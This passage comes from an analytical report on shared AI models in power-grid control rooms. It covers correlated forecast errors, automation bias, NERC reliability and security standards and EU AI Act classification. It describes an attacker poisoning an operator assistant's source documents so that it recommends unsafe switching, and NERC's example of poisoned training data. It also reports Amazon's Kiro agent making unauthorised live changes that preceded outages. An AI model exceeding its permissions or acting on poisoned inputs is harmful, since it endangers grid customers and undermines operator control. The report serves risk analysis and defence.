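| Reserve, keeping back 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Factories and public appeals | 1,400 | 800 |
| Rotating cuts | 800 | 0 |

The rotating cuts amount to about 0.6 per cent of demand. If a home draws 4 kilowatts on such an evening, about 200,000 homes are without power at any one time. That is a serious failure in dangerous heat, but far from a blackout. With the steam plants running, the operators would have needed only 1,000 megawatts of the reserve and no cuts.

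The outcome is worse if the operators put off the rotating cuts and cover the last 800 megawatts from the reserve they had kept back. If a 1,200-megawatt unit then breaks down, the remaining 400 megawatts of reserve cover a third of the loss. Every generator is then at its maximum, so the governors can't add any more power, and demand falls only because motors slow down with the frequency. If demand drops by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in frequency, the frequency settles at about 59.6 hertz. Losing a second unit of that size would take it almost to 59 hertz, and relays would start cutting off customers before it fell that far.

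These relays measure frequency locally and use no forecast, so the shared model doesn't weaken them. They can fail for other reasons. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) describes a blackout in Chile on 25 February 2025 that began when a fault in a protection system shut down the main north–south line. The south-central part of the grid collapsed within seconds as its automatic defence schemes malfunctioned.

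Restoration is the last barrier. Staff restart a dead grid from plants that need no outside power, or from a neighbour's live lines. Spain and Portugal restored power within 12 to 16 hours, partly thanks to connections with France and Morocco. If all ten areas went dark together, they could get such help only from grids across their outer borders. The demand model would also be little use, because after hours without power on a hot night, nearly every air conditioner starts at once. Staff can handle this by reconnecting customers in small blocks, which is slow.

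Suppose there are five barriers before restoration (early correction, staff, neighbours, ordered cuts and relays) and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, one shared error in 100,000 ends in a blackout. If the shared model makes each of the first three fail half the time, the figure rises to one in 800. If a bad emergency plan or a communications failure also makes the last two fail together one time in 50, it rises to one in 400. These probabilities are guesses, but in this example the risk is still small after rising 250-fold, because the last two barriers don't need the forecast.

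### Ten control rooms with the same bad advice

Now suppose the ten operators share a control model that recommends switching actions. On a mild, sunny Sunday, demand is low and the voltage on their 400-kilovolt lines is already 422 kilovolts. Power starts to oscillate between the areas. In the model's training, reconnecting idle lines damped such oscillations, so it recommends reconnecting them in every control room. But lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, as they did in Spain. Each operator that reconnects its lines adds 6 kilovolts in its own area and 2 in each neighbouring area.

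If one operator acts alone, its voltage rises to 428 kilovolts. If all ten act, an area with four neighbours reaches:

422 + 6 + (4 × 2) = 436 kilovolts

At 435, some generators may disconnect. Every operator had first tested the recommendation with conventional power-flow software, which calculated 428 and gave no warning because each test left the neighbours' lines unchanged.

The barriers that kept the first case under control are much weaker here. Staff have only minutes to judge advice that resembles something that has worked before, and the neighbours are adding to the problem. Ordered power cuts and automatic load shedding can raise an already high voltage further. The remaining barriers are automatic voltage control at power plants, if it works properly, and a reliability coordinator, who would have to notice ten similar requests and stop most of them. Once generators start to disconnect,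 a blackout could follow within seconds.

An attacker could produce such a case on purpose. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a transmission operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' advisories. The attacker alters one of those sources or a model update, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. Hurried staff may accept it because it appears to follow procedure. Other software may reuse the false information, which delays the recovery. Their example involves one operator, but an altered supplier's advisory could reach assistants at many operators.

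For now, few operators have software that could cause the second case. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts GridOptions, the Dutch switching adviser, among the first AI tools of its kind in a control room and describes the deployment of such tools as at an early stage. GridOptions also offers several plans, so ten operators using it could choose different ones, though many would probably choose the same plan if it came first on every list.

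### How well people check automated advice

Both cases depend on staff noticing that the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, may lead them to overlook a problem that the software doesn't flag or to follow wrong advice. The first kind of error contributed to the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's staff took the absence of alarms as a sign that little was wrong.

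In a randomised experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This suggests that if control room staff can accept a forecast with one click, they should not have to fill in a form to change it.

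The evidence for automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowdworking site for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on suitable tasks, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it.

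Control-room staff are experts with a great deal at stake, so they should be better than crowdworkers at catching a model's errors. But most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions, which are hard to check when they are made. A forecast of 2 p.m. demand is also hard to check at 7 a.m., but by 2 p.m. operators can compare it with actual demand.

Experiments in control rooms are less common. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes one that used a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group worked through on-screen procedures, while the other also had an AI panel that named the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes a more direct way to measure over-reliance. Experts judge 20 tissue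 slides alone and then again with AI advice, and the researchers count how many correct answers the experts change to wrong ones after bad advice.

A grid operator could combine the two designs by running a simulated evening with a forecast that is deliberately too low. It should also test how staff respond when they can see that neighbouring operators have the same forecast. Agreement would probably make them more confident, even though it is no evidence that the forecast is right when the operators share a model.

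### Reconstructing what the software did

After a near miss, the ten operators would need to find out whether their ten errors had one cause, which may be difficult. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, so it can't show how common the problem is. The article also names outputs that nobody can audit as one reason utilities have not used AI more widely.

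There are good technical reasons to take the remark seriously. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies as well as on the model, and that the model may not give the same answer twice. To find out why an assistant recommended a switching action, investigators would need the exact model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the grid readings at that moment. Forecasting models are much easier to audit. Most give the same output for the same input, so the operator only has to save the inputs and the version.

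Al-Refai and colleagues list what an auditable agent requires, including a record of every tool it used, logs that reveal tampering, and numbered versions of its policies. They also warn against accepting explanations that only make an outcome sound reasonable afterwards. An agent's own account of its reasons could easily be such an explanation.

The operator may not have the records. Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain an automated decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Their examples are job applications and credit scores, but a utility using a model that runs on a supplier's computers is in much the same position. Storing logs is cheap, so the main obstacle is getting the supplier to agree to share them.

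Good records don't guarantee that anyone will spot an error quickly. ERCOT used its own reserve program, which involved no opaque AI, yet the program's requirements were too low for seven months of 2026. Ten operators with ten different suppliers could take even longer to discover that their systems all use the same base model.

### Has an AI model ever caused a blackout?

Searches of the web and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no blackout attributed to an AI model. The IEA's review of large blackouts in 2025 lists causes that long predate AI. A substation fire in Brazil cut off 10,000 megawatts, a fallen conductor started a blackout in the Czech Republic, and maintenance on high-voltage lines led to one in Mexico. In Iraq, two lines shut down in heat of nearly 50°C and the whole country lost power.

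Early explanations of a blackout are often wrong. After the Iberian blackout, people quickly blamed a cyberattack, sabotage or solar flares, according to MIT's *3 questions shedding light why power grids go dark*. Experts later concluded that no single technology was at fault. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) reports that officials had to counter speculation about unchecked AI during the wave of American computer outages in November 2026.

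The closest case is in cloud computing. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Amazon's coding tool Kiro made unauthorised changes to live systems. At least two outages followed, one lasting 13 hours, and customers lost access to cost-management services. Amazon blamed user error. Both accounts could be true if someone gave the tool too much access.

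The consultancy Gartner forecasts that a badly configured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 (IT Brief Australia, *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power*, 2026), but the forecast itself adds no evidence.

The lack of known cases is good evidence that AI has not been a major cause of blackouts so far. It is weak evidence about how safe control models are, because so few operators use them. A forecasting model could also have contributed to a blackout in a smaller way without anyone noticing. If a low demand forecast left a grid with too little reserve and a transformer then failed, investigators would probably record the transformer failure as the cause.

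### Why most errors end as a cost

A sceptic could argue that operators already cope with large errors, which almost always cost only money. ERCOT's mistaken reserve requirements caused no reliability problem, and PJM recovered within minutes when data centres drawing about 3,000 megawatts disconnected in July 2026. Bob Marshall, whose company's sensors recorded that event, told McLaughlin that operators and utilities routinely correct disturbances within milliseconds.

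The first worked case supports the sceptic, because most of the expected cost of a shared error would come from the controlled cuts. Suppose the rotating cuts last three hours and each megawatt-hour that customers go without costs them $10,000. The cuts then cost $24 million. The IEA puts the economic loss from Chile's blackout at about $450 million, so a blackout on a grid ten times as large might cost $4.5 billion. If one shared error in 400 leads to such a blackout, that adds about $11 million to the average cost of an error.

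This result depends heavily on the one-in-400 figure. At one in 100, the blackouts would add $45 million and outweigh the cuts. The real examples also make the barriers look more effective than they are. Texas had plenty of new batteries during ERCOT's mistake, and a sudden loss of demand is easier to handle than a shortage because most generators can reduce their output. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) notes that NERC had investigated the same kind of event in 2024. The grid survived both times, but the shared weakness remained two years later.

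The sceptic is probably right about forecasting models, because ordered cuts and relays work without them. The argument is much less convincing for control models, where the emergency measures could make things worse.

### Technical remedies and their limits

A second forecast from a different model would have helped most at 7 a.m., when the steam plants could still start in time. Licensing the model is cheap compared with acting on its false alarms. If running 3,000 megawatts of steam plants for ten hours costs an extra $30 per megawatt-hour, acting on each alarm costs $900,000. Suppose the second model prevents $24 million of cuts once every five years, or $4.8 million a year on average. It then pays for itself only if it raises no more than about five alarms a year. It provides no benefit if it fails on the same days as the first model, which may well happen if both were trained on the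 same mild summers. A simple formula that adds a fixed number of megawatts for each extra degree might be a better backup than a second complex model, because its forecast keeps rising past the old record.

An even cheaper safeguard is to check whether current conditions lie outside the training data. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a safety standard, ISO 21448, under which designers define the conditions a system is meant for, and the system detects when it has left them and switches to a safe fallback. A temperature above anything in the training data is easy to detect, and an automatic warning on Wednesday would probably have prevented most of the trouble in the first case. But unusual combinations of ordinary conditions are harder to detect. In a heatwave, all ten models would also hand over to staff at the same time, on one of the busiest days of the year.

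Conventional power-flow software can check a learned model's recommendation against the laws of physics. The calculation takes between a few seconds and about a minute, which is acceptable for most switching but too slow for emergency controls. These checks also did not help in the second case, because each covered only one operator's action. Operators would have to test all their pending actions together, which would require sharing their plans within minutes.

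Staggered updates would let one operator try a new version while the rest keep the old one, but the others would wait longer for improvements and security fixes. The bigger difficulty is that a short trial tends to miss rare faults. A two-week trial has only a 13 per cent chance of revealing a fault that shows up on one day in 100, and a spring trial won't reveal one that occurs only in record heat.

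Operators need an inventory of the AI they use before they can tell whether they share a model. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, citing the risk of a growing dependency (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities there will also have to report on their AI use twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). Thapa and colleagues recommend an "AI bill of materials" that lists the components behind each product, such as its data and model weights.

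An inventory of the AI models in use takes staff time, and suppliers may not want to reveal whose model they use. It will also miss some use, because employees consult public chatbots without telling anyone. A complete list would help an attacker choose which supplier to compromise. Even so, an inventory is probably the best place to start, because operators can't stagger updates or choose a truly different backup without knowing what they share.

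Regular drills without AI tools would keep staff able to schedule plants and switch lines by older methods. But drills take experienced people away from the control room, which is difficult when a grid operator has few of them. Announced drills also don't test whether staff can notice that a tool is wrong, which was the difficulty in the first case, because staff already know the tool is off. Grid operators should also run simulator sessions in which some of the advice is bad, without telling staff when.

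Stress tests could assume that every area's forecast is too low at the same time, whereas the usual reserve calculation assumes that most of the errors cancel out. Such a test would show that the ten operators need 6,000 megawatts of reserve and have 3,000. Holding the extra 3,000 megawatts all year at $5 per megawatt an hour would cost about $131 million. Holding it for only five hours on each of the 20 hottest days would cost $15 million, even at ten times that price. Nobody has measured how strongly operators' errors would be correlated under a shared model, so whoever designs the test has to guess. If the guess is too high, operators waste money on reserve they don't need, and if it is too low, they believe they have enough reserve when they don't. Even so, guessing at the correlation is probably better than assuming there is none, which is also a guess.

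Finally, operators can limit what software may do without approval, which Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment. The software gets only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and staff can undo what it has done. Separate software has to enforce the limits, or an agent could exceed them as Kiro did. These limits slow the software down, and speed is often the reason for buying it. People can also start approving actions out of habit, and then approval adds delay without adding much safety.

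A limit on each operator doesn't limit the total. If ten operators use the same model, and each one's software may move 200 megawatts without approval, a shared error can move 2,000 megawatts at once. A reliability coordinator could set a joint limit, but only if it knew which operators were using the same model.

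## What North American reliability standards cover

NERC reliability standards are the main binding rules for the North American bulk power system, and most were written before anyone sold learned models to control rooms. None specifically requires operators to disclose which model they use, so a reliability coordinator that wanted to know which operators use the same one would have to ask them. Some standards would still limit the damage from a shared error, others would not, and one or two could even encourage operators to share a model.

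### Making and enforcing a standard

Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005, two years after the blackout that began in Ohio. Anyone can propose a new standard to NERC. If a NERC committee accepts the proposal, a team made up mostly of industry experts drafts the text and publishes it for comment. Utilities, generating companies, large customers and others then vote in separate groups, and the draft needs a two-thirds majority weighted across the groups. It then goes to NERC's board and, for the United States, to FERC.

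FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write the text itself. An order with a deadline speeds up the work considerably. NERC's *Standards Prioritization* (2025) ranks projects with such a deadline as high priority. A project on an emerging risk can be ranked medium priority, which has no firm timeline, and a standard on shared models would probably start there.

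Six regional organisations check compliance through audits and investigations, and operators also report their own violations. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, though most violations are minor and bring far smaller fines. The standards apply only to organisations that own, operate or use the bulk power system. A software company that sells forecasts to ten operators does none of these things, so all the duties fall on its customers, and NERC can't audit or fine the company for a bad model.

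### Planning and reserves

TPL-001 covers planning from one to ten years ahead. Planners simulate the loss of each major element and of certain combinations, such as two circuits on the same towers, or a short circuit followed by a breaker that fails to open. The grid must stay within its limits in each simulation, although for some combinations planners may assume that customers lose power. The combinations do not include the loss of a group of devices that share only their software.

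The standard's list of extreme events includes the loss of two power stations from a single cause, such as wildfires, a successful cyberattack or a problem with similarly designed nuclear plants. A design problem that shuts several plants is a common-cause failure, much like a flaw in a shared AI model. But if a simulation shows that an extreme event would start a cascade, planners have to evaluate possible remedies without having to adopt one. They can also add events based on operating experience, but this is of little help for shared AI models because no known blackout began with one.

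TPL-001 requires planners to vary some of their assumptions, such as future demand, which might show that a region needs another power line. It does not affect how many plants start up on the record-hot Thursday in the earlier example, for which the ten operators' shared model forecast 6,000 megawatts too little demand.

A newer standard, TPL-008, phases in over several years and requires planners in the same zone to study the same extreme heat and cold. It is a useful precedent because it shows that NERC can require neighbours to run a joint test. But if the planners all used one model to convert temperature into demand, any error in that model would affect all their results.

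BAL-002 sets the reserve for sudden losses. A balancing authority, or a group that shares reserves, must prepare to have at least enough to cover its most severe single contingency, usually the loss of its largest generating unit or import. After a large loss, it has 15 minutes to bring its area control error back to zero, or to its value before the loss if that was negative. The ten operators' largest unit produced 1,200 megawatts, so they would have needed 1,200 megawatts of reserve as a group. They held 3,000 megawatts, well above the requirement but only half the shortage.

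BAL-002 counts only sudden events, such as a tripped generator, as contingencies, so a forecast error that builds up over an afternoon does not qualify. A shared controller disconnecting several plants within a minute would qualify, but the 15-minute rule would not apply if the combined loss exceeded the most severe single contingency. This exemption is fair to operators, who should not be fined for failing to cover a loss they were not told to prepare for, but it means the rule does not cover simultaneous failures this large, which a shared controller could cause.

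BAL-001 does apply to forecast errors, because it limits how far the area control error may depart from zero for more than 30 consecutive minutes, whatever the cause. But operators can meet that limit by cutting off customers' power, so the ten operators could have complied with both standards throughout their rotating cuts.

### Checks in the control room

TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to ensure its grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after the next contingency. Reliability coordinators have a similar duty under another standard, so in principle two organisations check the same lines. In 2003, MISO and FirstEnergy both lost the tools for these assessments on the same afternoon. These duties should shorten any similar gap in monitoring.

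The two checks are not necessarily independent. NERC's definition of a real-time assessment explicitly allows an operator to get it from a third party, and nothing in TOP-001 prevents a coordinator and the operators below it from choosing the same supplier. TOP-001 requires duplicate data equipment with diverse routes inside the main control centre, tested every 90 days, but there is no similar requirement for two different models. An operator could therefore send its data along two separate routes to the same flawed model.

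A voltage emergency can also develop in less than half an hour. If ten control rooms all reconnected idle lines on the advice of one model, an assessment made beforehand would show a safe grid, and the next one might come after generators had started to disconnect.

Two further standards, TOP-010 for operators and IRO-018 for reliability coordinators, cover the quality of the data and analysis behind these assessments. Each organisation must set criteria for judging quality, show control-room staff the results and have a procedure for dealing with problems. It must also have a monitor that alerts staff if the alarm software fails. With such a monitor, FirstEnergy's operators would probably not have spent more than 90 minutes unaware that their alarm software had stopped.

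These rules would catch a learned model that crashed or gave absurd results, but they would be worse at catching plausible errors. Operators choose their own criteria, and for conventional software they usually check whether it found a solution and how closely that solution fits the readings. But a learned power-flow model may always return an answer, as GENCO does, or lose accuracy without any change in its power mismatch, as LUMINA did. An operator could solve much of this problem by regularly comparing the learned model with a conventional solver, which the present text would allow but doesn't require.

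### May a backup centre run the same model?

EOP-008 requires operators to keep working if they lose their main control centre, and allows them at most two hours to switch to the backup. The main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other. Two copies of one model on separate computers meet that requirement, because either copy would keep running if the other's building burned down.

EOP-008 also requires a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main centre. This helps staff who move to the backup in an emergency, because they need familiar tools. But the easiest way to keep the centres consistent is to install the same model, with the same version and settings, in both. The standard therefore protects against fires, floods and power cuts but leaves operators exposed to a software fault present at both sites. FirstEnergy's alarm server and its backup failed in this way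 in 2003.

If the model runs on a supplier's computers, neither centre would depend on the other, but both would depend on the supplier. An auditor might object if the operator could not do its job without the model, but would probably accept the arrangement if the model only gives advice.

### When a supplier updates the model

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security. CIP-002 determines which equipment they protect and classifies it as high, medium or low impact. The standards apply to a device only if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool that staff rely on for real-time switching advice would probably qualify, but a model that forecasts the next day's demand, the kind of AI that operators use most, probably would not.

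CIP-002 also judges impact mostly by site. For example, a shared computer system at a power plant counts as medium impact if it could disrupt 1,500 megawatts of generation there. This criterion accounts for the added risk of sharing a system, but only within a single plant. A program that controlled 100 megawatts at each of fifteen plants could also disrupt 1,500 megawatts without meeting the criterion, although a control centre that ran all fifteen might be in scope under another one.

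CIP-010-4 requires operators to record a baseline configuration for each high- and medium-impact system, covering the operating system, installed application software, any custom software, open network ports and security patches. Operators must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline. Whether a model update needs authorisation therefore depends on whether it is delivered in a way that changes one of these items.

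| How the new model arrives | Does the baseline change? |
|---|---|
| In a new version of an installed program | Yes |
| As a new file of weights for the same version | Unclear, because the list names software and patches but not model weights |
| On the supplier's own computers | Probably not, because the operator's devices stay the same |

The CrowdStrike failure exposed a similar gap between software and configuration files. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a model update can change the recommendation an operator sees without going through the utility's change process. A supplier might switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee might connect an approved tool to new data. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on these standards, so it benefits if utilities worry about them, but the list in CIP-010 supports its reading.

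Even for a formal change, the operator only has to verify that security controls such as passwords, access rules and malware protection still work. It doesn't have to check whether the new model forecasts demand correctly in a heatwave. The operator could therefore follow every rule and still install an update that makes the model's forecasts 5 per cent too low on every hot day.

FERC (2025) proposed to approve eleven modified CIP standards and new definitions. The changes are meant to accommodate virtual machines, which let several separate systems run on one computer, so they were not written with learned models in mind.

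CIP-013 requires operators to have a plan for managing security risks from suppliers of high- and medium-impact systems. Among other things, the plan must cover how suppliers report incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the operator checks that software is genuine and unaltered. These software checks could stop an attacker from installing a fake update, but they would not stop a genuine update that contains an accidental error.

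Ten operators could also assess the same supplier separately, each correctly find it satisfactory, and all buy from it. None would have to consider how many neighbours had reached the same conclusion. Careful assessment might even lead more operators to share a supplier, if it showed them all that one had the best security.

### What NERC has said about AI

A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations left cloud services and the supply chain out of its scope. Operators are most likely to end up with the same model by sharing a supplier or using a model in the cloud, though leaving these out may have been sensible for a paper about control-room uses.

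NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes the AI risk as an attacker poisoning the training data. In its example, a poisoned dataset causes automatic voltage-control software to adjust several transformers back and forth, and customers lose power. This description doesn't cover unintentional errors in a shared model, which could have the same effect on the grid.

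AI ranked 18th among the 34 risks in the survey. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, reports that 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. Differences near the middle or bottom of such a long list don't mean much, but AI was clearly not among the industry's main worries.

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) narrowed a longer list of risks to 22 and ranked AI 21st, above only regulatory lag, the risk that rules fall behind technology. NERC scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then reduced the total for existing safeguards. The table compares AI with two other risks through which a shared model could fail.

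| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Overall score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 4 | 4.67 | 10.3 | 1 |
| Cloud compromise | 3.75 | 4 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Attacks on AI tools | 2.25 | 3.33 | 4.5 | 21 |

AI ranked low more because of its likelihood score than its impact score. Part of the likelihood score depends on past incidents, and a risk with no known precedent gets the lowest mark on that part. This is reasonable for ranking familiar attacks, but it starts any new technology near the bottom. The ranking also doesn't show that a shared AI supplier is a minor risk, because an attack through one could equally be classed under supply chain, the category that ranked first.

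One impact criterion in the scoring is whether an incident could spread through common technology, suppliers or cloud services, and the highest score is for simultaneous disruption at many organisations. The criterion applies only to security incidents, as expected in a document about security, but it would be just as useful for forecasting mistakes and faulty control advice.

NERC then matched the 22 risks with 16 kinds of safeguard. It listed only one for AI, an incident response plan. It did not link AI to change control or supplier management, although it linked change control to 14 other risks. None of the Roadmap's recommendations is specifically about AI, and its list of risks to keep monitoring omits AI. The recommendation to speed up new rules for cloud services probably affects AI the most.

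### Cloud services and the "100-series"

Many suppliers would prefer to run their models on their own or rented computers and sell access over a network. The current CIP standards make that difficult for equipment in the high and medium classes. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, explains that the standards protect identifiable devices inside a network perimeter. A cloud service, however, may move between machines without the customer's knowledge.

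*What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, a consultant's post on Energy Central, argues that most such use is impossible today because a cloud provider would have to supply evidence for more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements, and can't. The security rules therefore unintentionally hinder the use of shared AI in the most important control rooms. They do much less to keep out forecasting tools, which mostly fall outside the 15-minute test, or models that an operator downloads and runs on its own computers.

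NERC's cloud project is meant to remove this barrier. The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards, but found this would require too many changes. It then proposed a parallel set, the 100-series, in which CIP-102 corresponds to CIP-002, CIP-113 to CIP-013, and so on. A new CIP-116 would address problems specific to the cloud.

Any system with a cloud component would have to follow the new 100-series standards. Operators with no cloud services could keep following the old rules, and any operator could choose to apply the new standards to all its systems. The new standards would set objectives instead of detailed controls. Each operator would write a security plan explaining how it meets the objectives, and auditors would check whether the operator had followed its plan.

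In *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects contracts with suppliers to become much more important. To show that it meets an objective, an operator might need records that only its supplier has. Morgan Lewis suggests contract terms on logs, incident reports, subcontractors and openness about changes. These terms could be very helpful with a shared model. Notice of changes would tell an operator when the model was about to be updated, and information about subcontractors could reveal whose base model the product used.

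But the terms would depend on each operator's bargaining power, and a small utility may not have much. The objectives also concern security, so a secure model with bad forecasts could satisfy them. And by making cloud services easier to use, the 100-series would probably lead more operators to the same few providers. Better security may well justify that, especially for small utilities that can't protect their own computers properly, but NERC should recognise the tradeoff.

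The project has moved more slowly than its drafters hoped. In March 2026, Folkerth gave September as the target for a first ballot. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that four drafts were open for informal comment from 8 July to 21 August, with a ballot expected later in the year. On 25 November, *BCSI in the Cloud* (Faulhefer, 2026) still described the series as proposed. The goal is to finish by the end of 2027. FERC would then need time to review the standards, and operators would need time to comply.

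### Good outcomes, one operator at a time

Defenders of the present system could argue that most of these gaps don't matter, because standards should set outcomes and leave the choice of tools to operators. A grid must stay within its limits whether the calculation is done by a neural network, a conventional solver or an engineer working by hand. An operator that violates a limit can't escape a fine by blaming its software, so it has a strong reason to test what it buys. Rules about particular kinds of AI would also go out of date quickly, and might force operators to keep worse tools.

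BAL-001 does not mention AI, but it has applied to forecasts made with machine learning since operators started using them. This is a good argument against writing a detailed standard for every new model.

Outcome rules work less well for correlated errors, because nearly all the standards apply to each operator separately. Suppose an operator would have to spend $1 million a year to run a different model from its neighbours, and this would save the ten areas $3 million a year in expected damage, spread evenly. The operator's own area would save only $300,000, so the operator has no financial reason to run a different model, although the ten areas together would gain $2 million a year. Outcome rules don't correct this unless a fine makes the operator pay for the effect on its neighbours. A fine would also come after the damage, and BAL-002 excuses operators from its recovery rule after the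 largest combined losses.

The objection also has limits. Some standards already apply to groups, such as BAL-002 for operators that share reserves and TPL-008 for planners in the same zone. Reliability coordinators exist because no single operator can see the whole grid, and they can already require operators to supply the data they need for their assessments. It is unclear whether that includes the name of a model's supplier. A short amendment could settle that without requiring anyone to buy a particular model.

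### How quickly the rules can change

NERC's response to data centres gives an idea of how long a new standard takes. NERC investigated the mass disconnection in Virginia on 10 July 2024, drew up an action plan for large loads, and was still publishing updates to the plan in early 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026). There was no mandatory standard yet.

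The process moved much faster after FERC intervened. On 16 July 2026, Patel reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* that FERC had directed NERC to file standards for data centres and other computational loads. On 19 August, NERC changed its plan for registering these loads, creating separate categories for owners and operators (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*). By mid-October the standards had passed their final ballot. They would cover loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

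The filing therefore came 28 months after the first large event, but only about four months after FERC's order. FERC must still approve the standards, and data centres will need time to comply. A larger disconnection happened in the month of the order.

Standards for inverters took far longer. The Blue Cut fire exposed inverters' common settings in August 2016, but FERC did not order a full set of standards until 2023. NERC had to deliver them in three batches, the last due in November 2026, more than ten years after the fire.

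A supplier could replace its forecasting model many times in either period. The Roadmap acknowledges that the industry's operating environment has changed faster than the standards. Slowness has some benefits, since engineers need time to find out what went wrong and a bad rule could make the grid less safe. But the data-centre rules addressed a problem that everyone could see and measure, because sensors recorded every sudden loss of demand. Rules on shared models would lack that advantage, because a shared forecast's part in a blackout would be much harder to see.

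### New York's audit of AI use

State regulators can move faster because they don't need an industry ballot. New York's audit of AI in gas, water and electric utilities, which began in September 2026, comes closest to an official search for common dependencies. A regulator that asks every utility the same questions can see whether several of them name the same supplier. The new requirement to report twice a year would also show whether the number of utilities sharing a supplier was growing.

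If utilities only have to name the products they use, the audit won't reveal a common base model. The regulator would also need to know each product's base model, its weather forecast or other main data source, and the date of its last update. Even then, the audit would cover only one state, and many grid operators cover several. New York's own grid operator answers mainly to FERC, so it may fall outside the audit.

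NERC could ask the same questions across the continent without waiting for a new standard. It has already used a formal data request and an industry alert to find out who can reach power plants remotely. The Roadmap reports that a large share of plants, perhaps including nearly all new ones, allow such access. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that the plan for next year's compliance checks also covers one form of concentration, "aggregation of control", under security. The phrase describes a company that controls many plants better than it describes a shared forecast, but NERC could extend the idea to AI suppliers.

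NERC would have to keep the answers confidential and repeat the request at least once a year as products changed. Still, it could have a first list of shared models within months, whereas the data-centre standards took more than two years to reach FERC.

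## What European law, government guidance and financial regulation cover

NERC's standards impose duties only on grid operators, not on the companies that sell them software. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) puts most of its duties on the makers of AI systems, but its strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems, and the forecasting models that operators use most will probably fall outside that class. Financial regulators in the EU and Britain go further and directly supervise some of the technology companies that many banks depend on.

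### Which grid software is high-risk?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the new definition, software qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its maker sells it only as a way to improve efficiency.

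The test based on failure could cover a lot of grid software. In the earlier example of ten operators using the same demand model, a forecast that was too low left about 200,000 homes without power in dangerous heat. A court could reasonably find that the model's failure had endangered people's health.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) take a narrower view. Under the draft, AI in critical infrastructure is a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of that infrastructure. The organisation using it must also be one that its government has formally identified as critical. The draft gives these examples for electricity:

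| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Guards a site with cameras, radar or drones | Yes |
| Forecasts demand | No |
| Forecasts the grid's imbalance every 15 minutes | No |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No |
| Flags anomalies for staff to check | No |
| Recommends actions as an assistant that predicts consumption | No |

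The draft acknowledges that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes such forecasts because it finds no direct link between the software and the harm. The ten operators' demand model would be excluded for the same reason.

A control-room adviser is harder to classify. Anomaly detection appears on both sides of the table, and the two descriptions differ mainly in how closely the software is tied to critical decisions. A switching adviser such as GridOptions could fit either description. A controller that cuts demand by itself to stop a voltage collapse would almost certainly be high-risk, because it acts directly to limit damage.

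Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This makes sense at a single site, but the draft doesn't address whether the backup runs the same model or whether several operators are relying on the same backup, as the ten operators were with their pooled reserve.

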